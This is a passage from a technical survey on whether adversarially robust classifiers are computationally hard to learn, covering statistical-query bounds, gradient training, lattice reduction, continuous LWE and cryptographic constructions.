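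Fragile features in images are also harder to separate from robust ones than the label coordinate is. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argued that the two kinds of feature are entangled, so that the texture of a dog's nose, for example, may be both a fragile feature and part of the robust feature that identifies the whole dog. The label coordinate can be deleted without changing the hidden directions. Fragile features in images can also be unreliable when the images are unaltered. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to fragile features that mislead the standard models. The label coordinate is correct on every unperturbed input, so ignoring it never improves accuracy on those inputs.

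## What the bound says about gradient-based training

The lower bound applies to neural networks only if training them amounts to making statistical queries. This is true of idealised gradient descent, which uses the data only through exact or nearly exact averages, so such training cannot find the robust classifier in the hidden-direction task. People usually draw the same conclusion about training in practice, and Bubeck and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they count stochastic gradient descent among the methods that fit the statistical-query model. But real training uses small batches of examples, and the learner can get more information from these than from an average.

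### A gradient is a list of averages

Training adjusts the weights w of a network f_w to reduce its average loss, where the loss ℓ(f_w(x), y) measures how wrong the output is on an input x with label y. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so for each weight w_i

∂/∂w_i (average loss) = average of ∂ℓ(f_w(x), y)/∂w_i.

For fixed weights, the quantity inside the right-hand average is a function of one labelled example. If it lies between −1 and 1, adding 1 and halving the result gives a valid query, and an answer accurate to within τ gives the derivative to within 2τ. Each training step therefore takes one query per weight. It takes two per weight if the oracle returns a separate average for each class, but the counting argument removes this factor of two, as it did for the label coordinate.

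The rest of the optimiser needs no further data, because momentum, adaptive step sizes and weight decay are computed from the current weights and the gradients already computed. Batch normalisation is a partial exception. It rescales each example by the mean and variance of its batch, so the gradient of one example depends on the others. In a very large batch, that mean and variance approximate population averages, which the learner can estimate with extra queries.

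For convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, gradient methods can be translated into statistical queries with almost no loss. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015), in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, worked out the queries and tolerances that several standard gradient methods need. They showed that, to estimate an average of vectors of length at most 1 to within 0.01 in d = 10,000 dimensions, 2d = 20,000 suitably chosen queries are enough with a tolerance of order 0.01, which corresponds to about 10,000 samples. This matches what a learner with direct access to samples needs, up to constants. Querying each coordinate of the gradient separately would require a tolerance of about 0.0001, which corresponds to about 10^8 samples.

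### Adversarial training asks the same kind of query

On each example, adversarial training uses the worst-case loss:

largest value of ℓ(f_w(x + z), y) over displacements z of length at most ε.

The search for the worst z uses only the example (x, y) and the current weights. Its result z(x, y) is therefore a function of one example, and so is the derivative of the loss at x + z(x, y). Each entry of the gradient is again the average of a function of one example, so the number of queries does not change. If the attack starts from a random displacement, the derivative averaged over the random starts is still a function of one example.

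For a linear rule, the search has an exact solution. With labels s = ±1 and logistic loss, the worst displacement points straight against the rule's weight vector, and the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−s(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖)).

The rule that uses only the label coordinate has w = (1, 0, …, 0) and b = −ρ/2, so its margin s(w·x + b) is ρ/2 on every input. Under attack, the margin drops to ρ/2 − ε. When ε > ρ/2, the rule is wrong on every attacked input, and adversarial training moves away from it.

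The statistical-query model does not count the computation inside a query, so the lower bound holds even if the inner search always finds the exact worst displacement. In practice, adversarial training can fail because the training attack is too weak, but a perfect attack would not help on the hidden-direction task.

### Counting the queries of one training run

A network with 10⁹ weights that trains for 10⁶ steps asks 10^15 queries, or about 2^50. The formal bound requires 2^(d^a) queries for some positive constant a that the proof does not compute. Ignoring the constant in front of d^a, the bound exceeds 2^50 only if d^a is above 50, which gives the following values:

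| Input dimension | Smallest exponent a for which the bound exceeds 2^50 |
|---|---|
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 0.33 |

With the exponent a = 1/8 from the general result of Diakonikolas and colleagues for one hidden direction, the dimension would have to reach 50^8, or about 4 × 10^13. An asymptotic bound therefore cannot show that this run fails at any particular dimension. It also cannot show that the run succeeds, because making more than the minimum number of queries doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

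The earlier calculation for ten points against eleven along one direction gives a lower bound of more than 10^30 queries at d = 10,000 and tolerance 10^(−6). The 10^15 queries of the example run would reveal fewer than one in 10^15 of the possible directions. The tolerance is also generous, since a batch of 4,096 examples estimates an average only to within about 0.016, and pooling all four billion examples of the run would estimate it only to within about 0.00002. If the run's gradients behaved like answers from the oracle, the run would almost certainly fail. However, nobody has published a comparable calculation for the larger robust radii that need many hidden directions.

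### Small batches reveal individual examples

The error of a minibatch gradient is random, which is easier for the learner to handle than the oracle's worst-case error. The lower bounds for the "honest" oracle cover random error, but that oracle draws a fresh sample for every query, whereas all 10⁹ entries of the gradient in a training step come from the same batch.

The difference is clearest with a batch of one. In logistic regression, the gradient on a single example is (p − y)·x, where p is the predicted probability of class 1. This gradient is a multiple of the input, so the learner has effectively seen the example. Averaging over more examples makes each one harder to recover, but how much harder depends on how precisely the computer stores the gradient.

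Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, made this dependence exact. In their model, training runs for T steps with batches of b fresh examples on a network with p weights. It clips each entry of each example's gradient to lie between −1 and 1, then rounds the batch average to a multiple of a small unit, here called λ. They proved three things:

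- If bλ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any learning algorithm that uses samples. If that algorithm is efficient, a neural network of polynomial size is enough.
- If bλ² is above a constant times log(Tp/η), a statistical-query algorithm with Tp queries of tolerance λ/8 can imitate gradient descent, with at most η extra error.
- For any batch size, gradient descent can imitate any statistical-query algorithm, provided that λ is at most about τ/16.

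The proof of the first result extracts a single example from batch averages. Suppose each example is a string of n bits. The average answer to a yes-or-no question over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so rounding an estimate with error below 1/(2b) gives the exact count. The learner finds how many examples in a batch begin with a given prefix and, in the same step, how many of those have a 1 in each later position. If exactly one example matches the prefix, these counts give its remaining bits. If several match, the learner extends the prefix by one bit, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and tries again with a new batch. If none match, it tries another batch. On average, it recovers one example after a number of batches proportional to n, and the example follows the data distribution exactly.

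This procedure relies on asking many questions about the same batch, which is impossible with an oracle that answers only one yes-or-no question per fresh batch. Yang proved that such an oracle is strictly weaker than access to samples.

Abbe and colleagues turn the procedure into training by using a network whose gradients are the answers to the queries. A simple model for one query h outputs 1 − w·h(x) and starts with w = 0, so it initially predicts label 1 everywhere and has a loss only on examples with label 0. With squared loss, one gradient step sets w to the batch average of h(x), with examples of label 1 counted as zero. The rest of the network then computes the next query from the answer stored in w.

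Gradient descent can learn parity functions, which no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn. Gaussian elimination finds a parity on 100 bits from roughly 100 samples, so gradient descent can imitate it with an extra error of 0.01 in on the order of a million steps, ignoring constants.

For the example run with η = 0.01, the logarithm in the second result is about 39. If the unspecified constant is 1, the thresholds are:

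| Rounding unit λ | Imitates any sample-based learner | Stays within statistical queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−8) | batches below 32 | batches above 2.6 million |
| 2^(−11) | batches below 256 | batches above 160 million |
| 2^(−24) | batches below 2.1 million | batches above 10^16 |

Batches of a few hundred or a few thousand examples fall in the left column or in the gap between the columns, where Abbe and colleagues do not know how powerful gradient descent is. Real hardware rounds each number relative to its size, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, nobody has proved that training with ordinary batch sizes is a statistical-query method, and the 2018 bound does not formally apply to it.

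This is less damaging to the inference than it sounds. Imitation gives gradient descent only the abilities of some existing sample-based learner, and Bubeck and colleagues believe that no efficient learner of any kind solves the hidden-direction task. If they are right, gradient descent fails at every batch size, but the conclusion now rests on a belief rather than a proof. If someone finds an efficient algorithm that works from samples, such as the lattice methods for very thin layers, a specially built network could carry it out by gradient descent. (The theorem is for inputs made of bits, so Gaussian data would need rounding first.)

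Abbe and colleagues don't think that modern deep learning works like their networks, which need extremely particular starting weights. No single network can learn everything, since that would break standard cryptography. They point out that even a mild restriction, such as requiring the network's output to be close to zero at the start, can change what gradient descent can learn. Nobody has shown that a standard network with random starting weights uses its batches to recover individual examples of hidden-direction data, and it would be surprising if one did.

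### Using the same data more than once

The results above assume a fresh batch at every step, but real training reuses the same examples many times. Abbe and colleagues also analysed full-batch gradient descent, which uses all N training examples at every step. It can imitate any learner that uses N samples if λ is below 1/(8N). Their proof that it can do no more than statistical queries allow requires Nλ² to exceed a constant times Tp·log(1/λ). With Tp = 10^15 and λ = 2^(−8), that takes more than 10^20 examples. The proof requires so many because each step depends on earlier answers from the same examples, so it has to cover every query the run might have made. For minibatches drawn repeatedly from a fixed training set, the most common practice, they expect similar results but give no proof.

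Later work has found a more natural way for reused data to help in single-index models, where the inputs are standard Gaussian and the hidden direction affects only the label, y = g(v·x) for some function g. With squared loss and fresh data, gradient descent behaves roughly like an algorithm limited to *correlational* queries, which measure how the label correlates with functions of x and are weaker than general statistical queries. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes this match as heuristic. The complexity of learning with correlational queries depends on the information exponent, the lowest degree above zero at which the Hermite expansion of g has a nonzero coefficient.

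If g = He₃, then y = z³ − 3z with z = v·x, and the information exponent is 3. The average of y·x is zero, so the label's correlation with the input does not reveal v. But the average of y³·x is 324·v, so a learner can recover v by cubing the labels before averaging. Cubing the label is allowed in a general statistical query but not in a correlational one.

Using an example twice has a similar effect. To first order, a step on (x, y) adds a multiple of y·x to a neuron's weight vector. The neuron's response to the same x then shifts by an amount proportional to y·‖x‖², so the next gradient on that example depends nonlinearly on y, and its Taylor series has terms with y², y³ and so on. On a fresh example, the shift depends on the earlier label instead, and it is much smaller because two independent Gaussian inputs are almost perpendicular.

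*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network trained by SGD with reused batches learns any fixed polynomial g from a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers training the layers one after the other with a particular schedule for reusing batches. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) finds that using a batch just twice can beat using fresh batches, even when the fresh batches contain more data. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) compares reused and fresh batches after two steps of training. With g = He₃ and suitable step sizes, the second step aligns the weights with the hidden direction when it reuses the first batch, but never when it uses a fresh one.

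None of this weakens the 2018 bound, which already covers queries that transform the label in any way. It also doesn't make the hidden-direction task easier, because the label there takes only two values. Any function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so cubing it adds no information. Each class also separately matches the Gaussian on all polynomials of degree up to m, so no function of the label can reveal a signal at degree m or below. The 2018 distributions are also symmetric about zero, and symmetric functions are among the cases that remain hard with reused batches.

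### Networks trained on hidden-direction data

Moment matching weakens the gradient towards the hidden direction. Suppose a neuron's weight vector has overlap t with the hidden direction, and the class first differs from the Gaussian at moment j. Near the start of training, the gradient's pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to t^(j−1). A random starting vector in 10,000 dimensions has t ≈ 0.01, so the pull is of order 10^(−6) for two points, where j = 4, and of order 10^(−38) for ten points, where j = 20. The loss is nearly flat near such a starting point, so the neuron hardly moves for most of its training.

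*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) proves how many samples a single neuron needs to find the hidden direction when it sees each example once. If only the variance along that direction is unusual, on the order of d·log²d samples are enough. If the variance is ordinary but the fourth moment is not, the neuron needs on the order of d³. In general, if the first unusual moment is the j-th, the rate is d^(j−1), and smoothing the loss can reduce it to about d^(j/2). For ten points (j = 20) at d = 10,000, these rates give 10^76 and 10^40 samples. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) adds that smoothing reaches the best rate only if the loss matches the data.

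Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, ran the experiment closest to the 2018 task. They trained two-layer networks with 5d hidden units to distinguish a standard Gaussian from a distribution with one hidden direction. Along that direction, the second distribution is a random choice of −1 or 1 plus Gaussian noise, rescaled to variance 1. With their settings, this is the two-point class from the earlier example, with a blur of σ ≈ 0.30 instead of 0.1.

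The networks needed at least on the order of d² samples per class. This matches the researchers' prediction for efficient algorithms in general, which rests on an unproven conjecture. Gradient descent therefore did about as well in this experiment as the best efficient algorithms should. An exhaustive search over possible directions succeeded with a number of samples proportional to d. Random features, a method that keeps the first layer fixed at its random starting values and trains only the output, did no better than guessing, even with on the order of d² samples. A network therefore has to move its first-layer weights towards the hidden direction to solve the task.

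Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units at d = 128 on a harder mixture. One class was a standard Gaussian, and the other differed from it in its mean, in its variance along a second direction and in a two-point pattern along a third. The network learned these differences in that order, with long plateaus in between, and needed more than a million steps to learn the two-point pattern. When they made the coordinates along the second and third directions agree in sign, the network learned the pattern after about 10,000 steps, because the easier direction helped it find the harder one. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also show no plateaus, so real images may contain similar correlations.

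The 2018 task has no such guide. The moment matching also covers products of positions along different directions, so a correlation between an easy and a hard direction cannot appear at low degree. The label coordinate is easy to learn, but it is constant within each class and doesn't point towards the hidden subspace. In ordinary training it even hinders learning the subspace, because once the network classifies everything correctly from this coordinate, the loss is close to zero and little gradient remains.

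A learner could try to get a more informative gradient by selecting which inputs to train on. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) studies this for learning with errors, a cryptographic problem in which the learner sees noisy linear equations in a secret, modulo a number q. The gradient can be much more informative about the secret when the inputs are not uniformly distributed. But to keep one example whose n coordinates are all below some number a, the learner must draw on the order of (q/a)^n examples. With q = 1,024, a = 512 and n = 100, that is 2^100. On the hidden-direction task, selecting inputs cannot get the learner past the bound, because the bound already covers queries that ignore any inputs the learner wants to leave out.

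Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains networks on the 2018 pair, with its many matched moments, several hidden directions and label coordinate. The two experiments above use the easy two-point case, and neither includes adversarial attacks on the trained networks.

### Failures of the training method

A network can also be non-robust because gradient descent is biased toward non-robust solutions, even when a robust one is easy to find. These failures fit the preprint's fourth explanation, that nobody has used the right algorithm yet, rather than its third, that the problem is intractable.

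Suppose the data in dimension d = 10,000 form 100 clusters, 50 for each class. Their centres are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 100, and each point is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. Let w₊ be the sum of the centres in the positive class and w₋ the sum of those in the negative class. A small network can classify by comparing w₊·x with w₋·x, counting negative values as zero. At a positive centre, w₊·x is 10,000 and w₋·x is 0. Noise changes each by about 700, so the network is almost always right.

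An adversary can subtract 1 per cent of every positive centre from the input and add 1 per cent of every negative centre. This perturbation has length 10 and brings both numbers to 5,000, so a slightly longer one changes the answer. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest centre withstands perturbations up to a length of about 70, minus a few units for noise. A learner can easily find that classifier by sorting the data into clusters by distance and averaging each cluster. This works because two points from the same cluster are about 141 apart, while two from different clusters are about 200 apart.

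Several theorems show that gradient descent tends towards non-robust solutions. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that on certain training sets, gradient descent with very small steps leads two-layer networks to such solutions, even though robust networks fit the same data. They traced this to gradient descent's tendency to maximise the margin on the training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same happens when the data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and that the trained networks still classify new unaltered data well. In a 2025 paper, Li and colleagues called the underlying pattern feature averaging, because each neuron learns a combination of many cluster centres. They also proved that training the network to predict the cluster, instead of just the class, makes it robust.

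A better training signal therefore fixes the network on clustered data, and the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are another case of this kind. But a failed training run alone is not enough to tell such cases from intractable ones. On the hidden-direction task, no change to the loss, the network or the optimiser helps as long as the learner uses the data only through statistical queries.

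Adversarial training provably works in some settings, including the model of Tsipras and colleagues. For linear rules, the worst-case logistic loss above is convex in w and b, so gradient descent finds its minimum, and Feldman and colleagues' results on convex problems show that a polynomial number of statistical queries is enough when the weights and gradients are bounded. On the hidden-direction task, adversarial training finds the best linear rule just as easily, but that rule is poor. For two points against three, once the attack can erase the label coordinate, every linear rule is wrong on at least a third of one class. Doing better requires a nonlinear classifier, and the guarantee no longer holds there because the worst-case loss is not convex.

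## Whether the hardness extends beyond statistical queries

Parity functions are the standard example of a problem that no efficient statistical-query learner can solve but some other efficient algorithm can. Each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2. With three input bits, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the secret set and 0 otherwise. The input 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, the input 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, and the input 111 with label 0 gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives s₃ = 1, and then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination solves such a system with 100 unknowns in a fraction of a second.

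The method works only if every equation is correct. If one label in ten is wrong, 100 randomly chosen equations are all correct only about once in 38,000 attempts, and that probability falls exponentially as the strings get longer.

Bubeck and colleagues knew of this exception but argued that the only problems with exponential statistical-query hardness and a known efficient algorithm involve linear equations over finite fields, whereas their task involves real numbers. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory". They also expected nearest-neighbour classification, which works from individual examples, to need exponentially many samples, because the classes share so many moments that a new point's distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution. Three years later, other researchers found an efficient algorithm for a closely related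 problem.

### Finding flat layers with lattice reduction

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) studies layers that are exactly flat and evenly spaced, so that each sample's position along the hidden direction v is a whole number times a known spacing. Its algorithm recovers v exactly, up to sign, from d + 1 samples in polynomial time. For two layers, the paper proves that no method can do this reliably from d − 1 samples. Without the blur, both classes in the example of two points against three satisfy the condition, with spacings of 1 and √3.

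The algorithm turns the geometry into a problem about whole numbers. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation: there are coefficients λ₁, …, λ_{d+1}, not all zero, for which

λ₁z₁ + … + λ_{d+1}z_{d+1} = 0.

The learner can compute these coefficients from the samples z₁, …, z_{d+1}. Taking the inner product of both sides with v gives the same relation between the positions along v, so

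λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0,

where the x's are the unknown whole numbers. The hidden direction no longer appears in the equation.

For example, take three samples in the plane, z₁ = (0.2, 1.1), z₂ = (−1.56, −0.08) and z₃ = (1.16, 0.38), with layers at −1 and +1. They satisfy z₁ − 2.4z₂ − 3.4z₃ = 0. Of the eight ways to assign signs to the samples, only (1, −1, 1) and its opposite make the same combination of signs equal zero. So, up to sign, v·z₁ = 1 and v·z₂ = −1, which gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

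In high dimensions the learner cannot try all 2^(d+1) sign patterns. It instead builds a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, in which an assignment of whole numbers gives a short vector only if it nearly satisfies the relation. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, then finds a fairly short vector in polynomial time, but it guarantees only that this vector is at most 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest.

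That guarantee is weak, but it is enough for exactly flat layers. LLL may return whole numbers as large as 2^(O(d)), which leaves about 2^(O(d²)) candidates. A wrong candidate can nearly satisfy the relation only by coincidence, and the closest one comes within about 2^(−O(d²)) of zero. The true positions give exactly zero, so a learner that computes the coefficients precisely enough can tell them apart. Zadik and colleagues keep about d⁴·(log d)² binary digits per coefficient. At d = 10,000 that is around 10^18 digits, so the algorithm is efficient in theory but impractical at that size.

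### Why the blur defeats the method

If the layers have some thickness, the true positions no longer satisfy the relation exactly, and a wrong candidate can come closer by chance. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) shows how much thickness lattice reduction can tolerate. The method takes 2d samples instead of d + 1, which gives d independent relations that a wrong candidate would have to satisfy at once. The best wrong candidate therefore comes only within about 2^(−O(d)) of zero, and the method tolerates layers of roughly that thickness.

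Their theorem doesn't require even spacing either. Suppose that every position is close to a sum of whole-number multiples of s known lengths, with multiples of size at most B. The method then works if the positions are off by less than

2^(−C·d·s²)·B^(−C·s)

for a sufficiently large constant C. Any finite set of points fits this description, because each point can serve as its own length.

This matters for the 2018 construction because Hermite roots are not evenly spaced. The roots of He₄ are about ±0.742 and ±2.334. The ratio of the two sizes, √2 + √3, is irrational, so no evenly spaced grid that includes zero contains all four roots. The theorem of Zadik and colleagues therefore stops applying at four points, but the theorem of Diakonikolas and Kane still applies. The roots come in pairs ±x, so ten roots need only five lengths. Diakonikolas and Kane's theorem also requires lengths of bounded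 size, while the largest root of He_m is close to 2√m. Dividing every length by about 2√m and allowing larger multiples solves this with almost no loss.

So if the layers were exactly flat, the one-direction version of the 2018 task would be easy. A learner could find v almost perfectly from 2d samples of one class and then classify by position along v. Both theorems assume a single hidden direction. If there were several, each would add its own solution to the same relations, so an extension looks plausible, but neither paper proves one.

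However, Bubeck and colleagues gave their layers a blur variance of 1/m², which makes them far too thick for lattice reduction. If C = 1, the ten-point class at d = 10,000 needs layers thinner than 2^(−250,000), or about 10^(−75,000), and even the two-point class needs about 10^(−3,000). The earlier examples used thicknesses of 0.03 and 0.1. Ordinary 64-bit numbers keep about 16 significant digits, so rounding the samples to store them would make the layers too thick. More data does not help much, because with n samples the exponent d·s² is multiplied by n/(n − d), which is 2 at n = 2d and never falls below 1.

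The limitation comes from LLL's exponential approximation factor. The thickness that LLL can handle shrinks exponentially as d grows, while the blur in the 2018 task shrinks only like a small power of 1/d.

### Whether this was the breakthrough

No statistical-query lower bound applies to exactly flat layers, so lattice reduction has not beaten one. The chi-squared distance in the counting argument is infinite there, and a learner can find v with very few queries. Suppose v is on a list of 3 × 10^43 candidate directions. The learner asks how often a sample lies exactly on a layer of at least one direction in the first half of the list. The true average is 1 if v is in that half and 0 if it isn't, because a sample has zero probability of landing exactly on the layers of a wrong direction. Halving the list each time takes about 145 queries, even at a tolerance of 0.4. Each query takes an enormous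 amount of computation to evaluate, but the statistical-query model doesn't count that computation.

The prediction of Bubeck and colleagues has therefore not been refuted for their own, blurred distributions. Their reason for it is weaker than it looked in 2018, because exact structure in real-valued data can be as useful to an algorithm as exact equations over a finite field. Diakonikolas and Kane describe their method as a new kind of efficient algorithm, beyond Gaussian elimination, that the usual restricted models do not capture.

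### Sum-of-squares and low-degree evidence

Statistical queries are one of several restricted models that theorists use as evidence of hardness. Another is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly powerful convex relaxations of a search problem. A third is the class of tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data, with degree roughly logarithmic in the input size. For two flat layers, earlier work had shown that sum-of-squares methods fail below about d^(3/2) samples and low-degree polynomials below about d². At d = 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, these thresholds are a million and 100 million samples, while lattice reduction needs 10,001.

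These bounds provide little evidence about the 2018 task, even apart from the lattice result. They concern two or three flat layers, where the gap is between d samples and d², whereas the 2018 claim is about exponential difficulty with many matched moments.

Defenders of the restricted models reply that lattice reduction fails under small amounts of noise and that the models predict the difficulty of noisy problems. Hopkins stated this precisely in his 2018 thesis as the low-degree conjecture. Under the conjecture, if low-degree polynomials can't distinguish data with a hidden signal from pure noise, and the problem is sufficiently symmetric, then no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them once a little extra noise corrupts the data.

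For Gaussian data, the extra noise replaces each sample z with √(1 − δ²)·z + δ·z′, where z′ is a fresh Gaussian vector. Along the hidden direction, this is the same blur that Bubeck and colleagues use, with δ in place of σ. But the conjecture keeps δ constant as d grows, whereas their σ must shrink because a constant blur would eventually merge the classes. The low-degree conjecture would therefore not have covered the 2018 task even if it were true.

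The conjecture is also false as Hopkins stated it. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that also ruled out slower algorithms, and the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) treats the original as refuted. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproved the standard polynomial-time form for binary data. Its counterexample is a family of random graphs with a hidden signal that low-degree polynomials can't detect at all. A simple test based on matrix rank still detects the signal after every edge is redrawn at random with a fixed probability, and it runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

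*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a noisy system of equations modulo 2 for which low-degree predictions suggest exponential difficulty, although a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The system lacks the symmetry that Hopkins's conjecture requires, so it tests only the broader intuition behind that conjecture.

Both counterexamples from 2026 contain algebraic structure that survives noise, and nobody has found such structure in the blurred Hermite layers. But noise alone no longer justifies inferring from the failure of restricted algorithms that all efficient algorithms fail.

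### Evidence from lattice problems

A reduction gives stronger evidence, because it shows that an efficient algorithm for one problem would also solve another that people have tried hard to solve. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, provided one for layered Gaussian data. Much of modern lattice-based cryptography rests on the noisy equations of learning with errors (LWE). In the continuous version, which *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2023) defines compactly, the learner sees pairs (a, b), where a is a Gaussian vector and

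b = γ·(a·v) + noise, modulo 1.

The direction v is secret and γ is a known number. For example, if γ = 3 and a·v = 0.75, then b is 0.25 plus a little noise. The task is to find v, or just to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which b is random and unrelated to a.

Selecting the pairs with b near 0 gives Gaussian pancakes. For those pairs, γ·(a·v) is close to a whole number, so the vectors a lie in layers spaced 1/γ apart.

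Bruna and colleagues gave a polynomial-time quantum reduction to continuous LWE from worst-case lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in an arbitrary lattice. An efficient algorithm for randomly generated continuous LWE would therefore yield an efficient quantum algorithm for every instance of those lattice problems. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later gave a reduction from ordinary LWE in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022). According to *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), the hardness of continuous LWE also follows from assuming that certain lattice problems are hard for classical algorithms. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists hidden backdoors in machine-learning models and public-key encryption schemes based on Gaussian pancakes among the applications of this hardness.

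The reductions allow noise that shrinks like a power of 1/d, as the 2018 blur does. They also explain why LLL fails at that noise level. LLL approximates the shortest lattice vector only to within an exponential factor, but solving the noisy problem would require a polynomial factor, which no known efficient algorithm achieves.

### Whether the reductions cover the 2018 pair

Bruna and colleagues say their work addresses the question of computational hardness left open by the 2019 version of Bubeck and colleagues' paper. But the layers in continuous LWE are evenly spaced, unlike those in the 2018 pair. The gaps between the roots of He₁₀ grow from 0.97 in the middle to 1.28 at the ends. The weights also differ, and evenly spaced layers match the Gaussian moments only approximately. No reduction for the exact Hermite pair appears to have been published.

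A similar task with evenly spaced layers does inherit the hardness. Given continuous-LWE pairs (a, b), we put a in class 0 if b is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, put it in class 1 if b is within 0.05 of 1/2, and discard the rest. About a tenth of the pairs fall in each class, and the layers of one class lie halfway between those of the other. If b were independent of a, both classes would have the same Gaussian distribution, and no classifier could beat chance. An efficient learner that beats chance on the layered classes would therefore distinguish continuous LWE from random pairs.

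Extra hidden directions barely weaken this argument. Anyone with samples that have one hidden direction can append more layered coordinates and rotate the result at random. The distributions with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k layered directions form a chain. If an algorithm can tell the two ends of the chain apart, some step must account for at least 1/k of the difference, and that step is the one-direction problem. The argument loses only a factor of k, compared with m^(O(k)) in the statistical-query proof. The robust radius then depends on how widely the layers can be spaced before the lattice evidence stops applying.

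The label coordinate carries over unchanged because its reduction works for any learner, so a task of the 2018 type is hard for every efficient algorithm if the lattice problems are. For the exact Hermite pair, the lattice argument is only an analogy, although a fairly good one. The one known attack on thin layers needs thinner layers for Hermite roots than for an even grid, with a factor of s² in the exponent, so uneven spacing doesn't seem to help the learner.

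### A task built from a trapdoor generator

Bubeck and colleagues had meanwhile used another approach to show hardness for all efficient algorithms. Their 2018 follow-up note, which became part of the 2019 paper, uses a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that lets its holder distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Unlike their simpler generator example, this task is meant to have an efficient classifier, and the learner's difficulty is finding the key.

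They chose the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. Its modulus is N = pq, where p and q are large primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A random seed determines a starting number x₀ that is a perfect square modulo N. Each later number x_{i+1} is the square root of x_i modulo N that is itself a perfect square modulo N. Each number contributes one output bit, which is 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd.

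For p = 7, q = 11 and x₀ = 4, the square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, of which only 9 is itself a square modulo 77. The sequence continues 9, 25, 16, 4, and the output bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. Someone who knows p and q can find each root quickly by working modulo 7 and modulo 11 separately and combining the results. To someone who doesn't know the factors, the output is computationally indistinguishable from random bits, even if they know the seed, provided the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. Under this standard assumption, recognising squares modulo N is hard for anyone who doesn't know the factors.

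Class 0 consists of random strings, and class 1 of strings that contain a seed followed by the generator's output. A number of samples proportional to the key length is enough to determine a robust classifier, and a coordinate that contains the label makes ordinary classification trivial. As in the simpler example, the classes stay separated even if an adversary flips a constant fraction of the bits. Flipping r bits moves a string a distance of √r, so the robust radius is of order √d, the same order as the norm of the inputs. The radius in the statistical-query theorem is only about √(log d).

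### The flaw and its repair

The robust classifier exists, but Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed that it may not be efficient. To check a string with the key, the classifier reads the seed, recomputes the output and compares it with the rest of the string. If the adversary flips one bit of the seed, the recomputed output is unrelated to the rest of the string. The key doesn't help to reconstruct the seed from damaged output, a task that Degwekar and colleagues connect to long-standing open questions in computational number theory.

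The classifier can try every string near the input, but the number of strings grows exponentially with the number of flips. For a string of 10,000 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10^11 ways to flip three bits and about 3 × 10^33 ways to flip ten. The task as first published therefore has an efficient robust classifier only against a constant number of flips. Against larger perturbations, it may be another case in which a robust classifier exists but nobody can evaluate it.

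An error-correcting code solves the problem by adding redundancy to a string, so that a decoder can restore the original after some of the bits have changed. If both classes consist of encoded strings, the classifier first decodes the input, which undoes the adversary's changes, and then uses the key. Efficient codes can correct a constant fraction of flipped bits, so the radius remains of order √d. Learning also stays hard, because a learner that worked on encoded strings could be applied to unencoded ones by encoding them first. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and this repair in the 2019 version.

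Degwekar and colleagues also weakened the assumption. They replace the generator with a pseudorandom function F, which assigns a bit to every string x and looks random to anyone without its key. Each example in class 0 encodes x followed by F(x), and each example in class 1 encodes x followed by the opposite bit. A classifier with the key withstands flips in an eighth of the bits, but a learner without it must predict F on strings it hasn't seen. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography already makes this assumption.

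### From hard tasks back to cryptography

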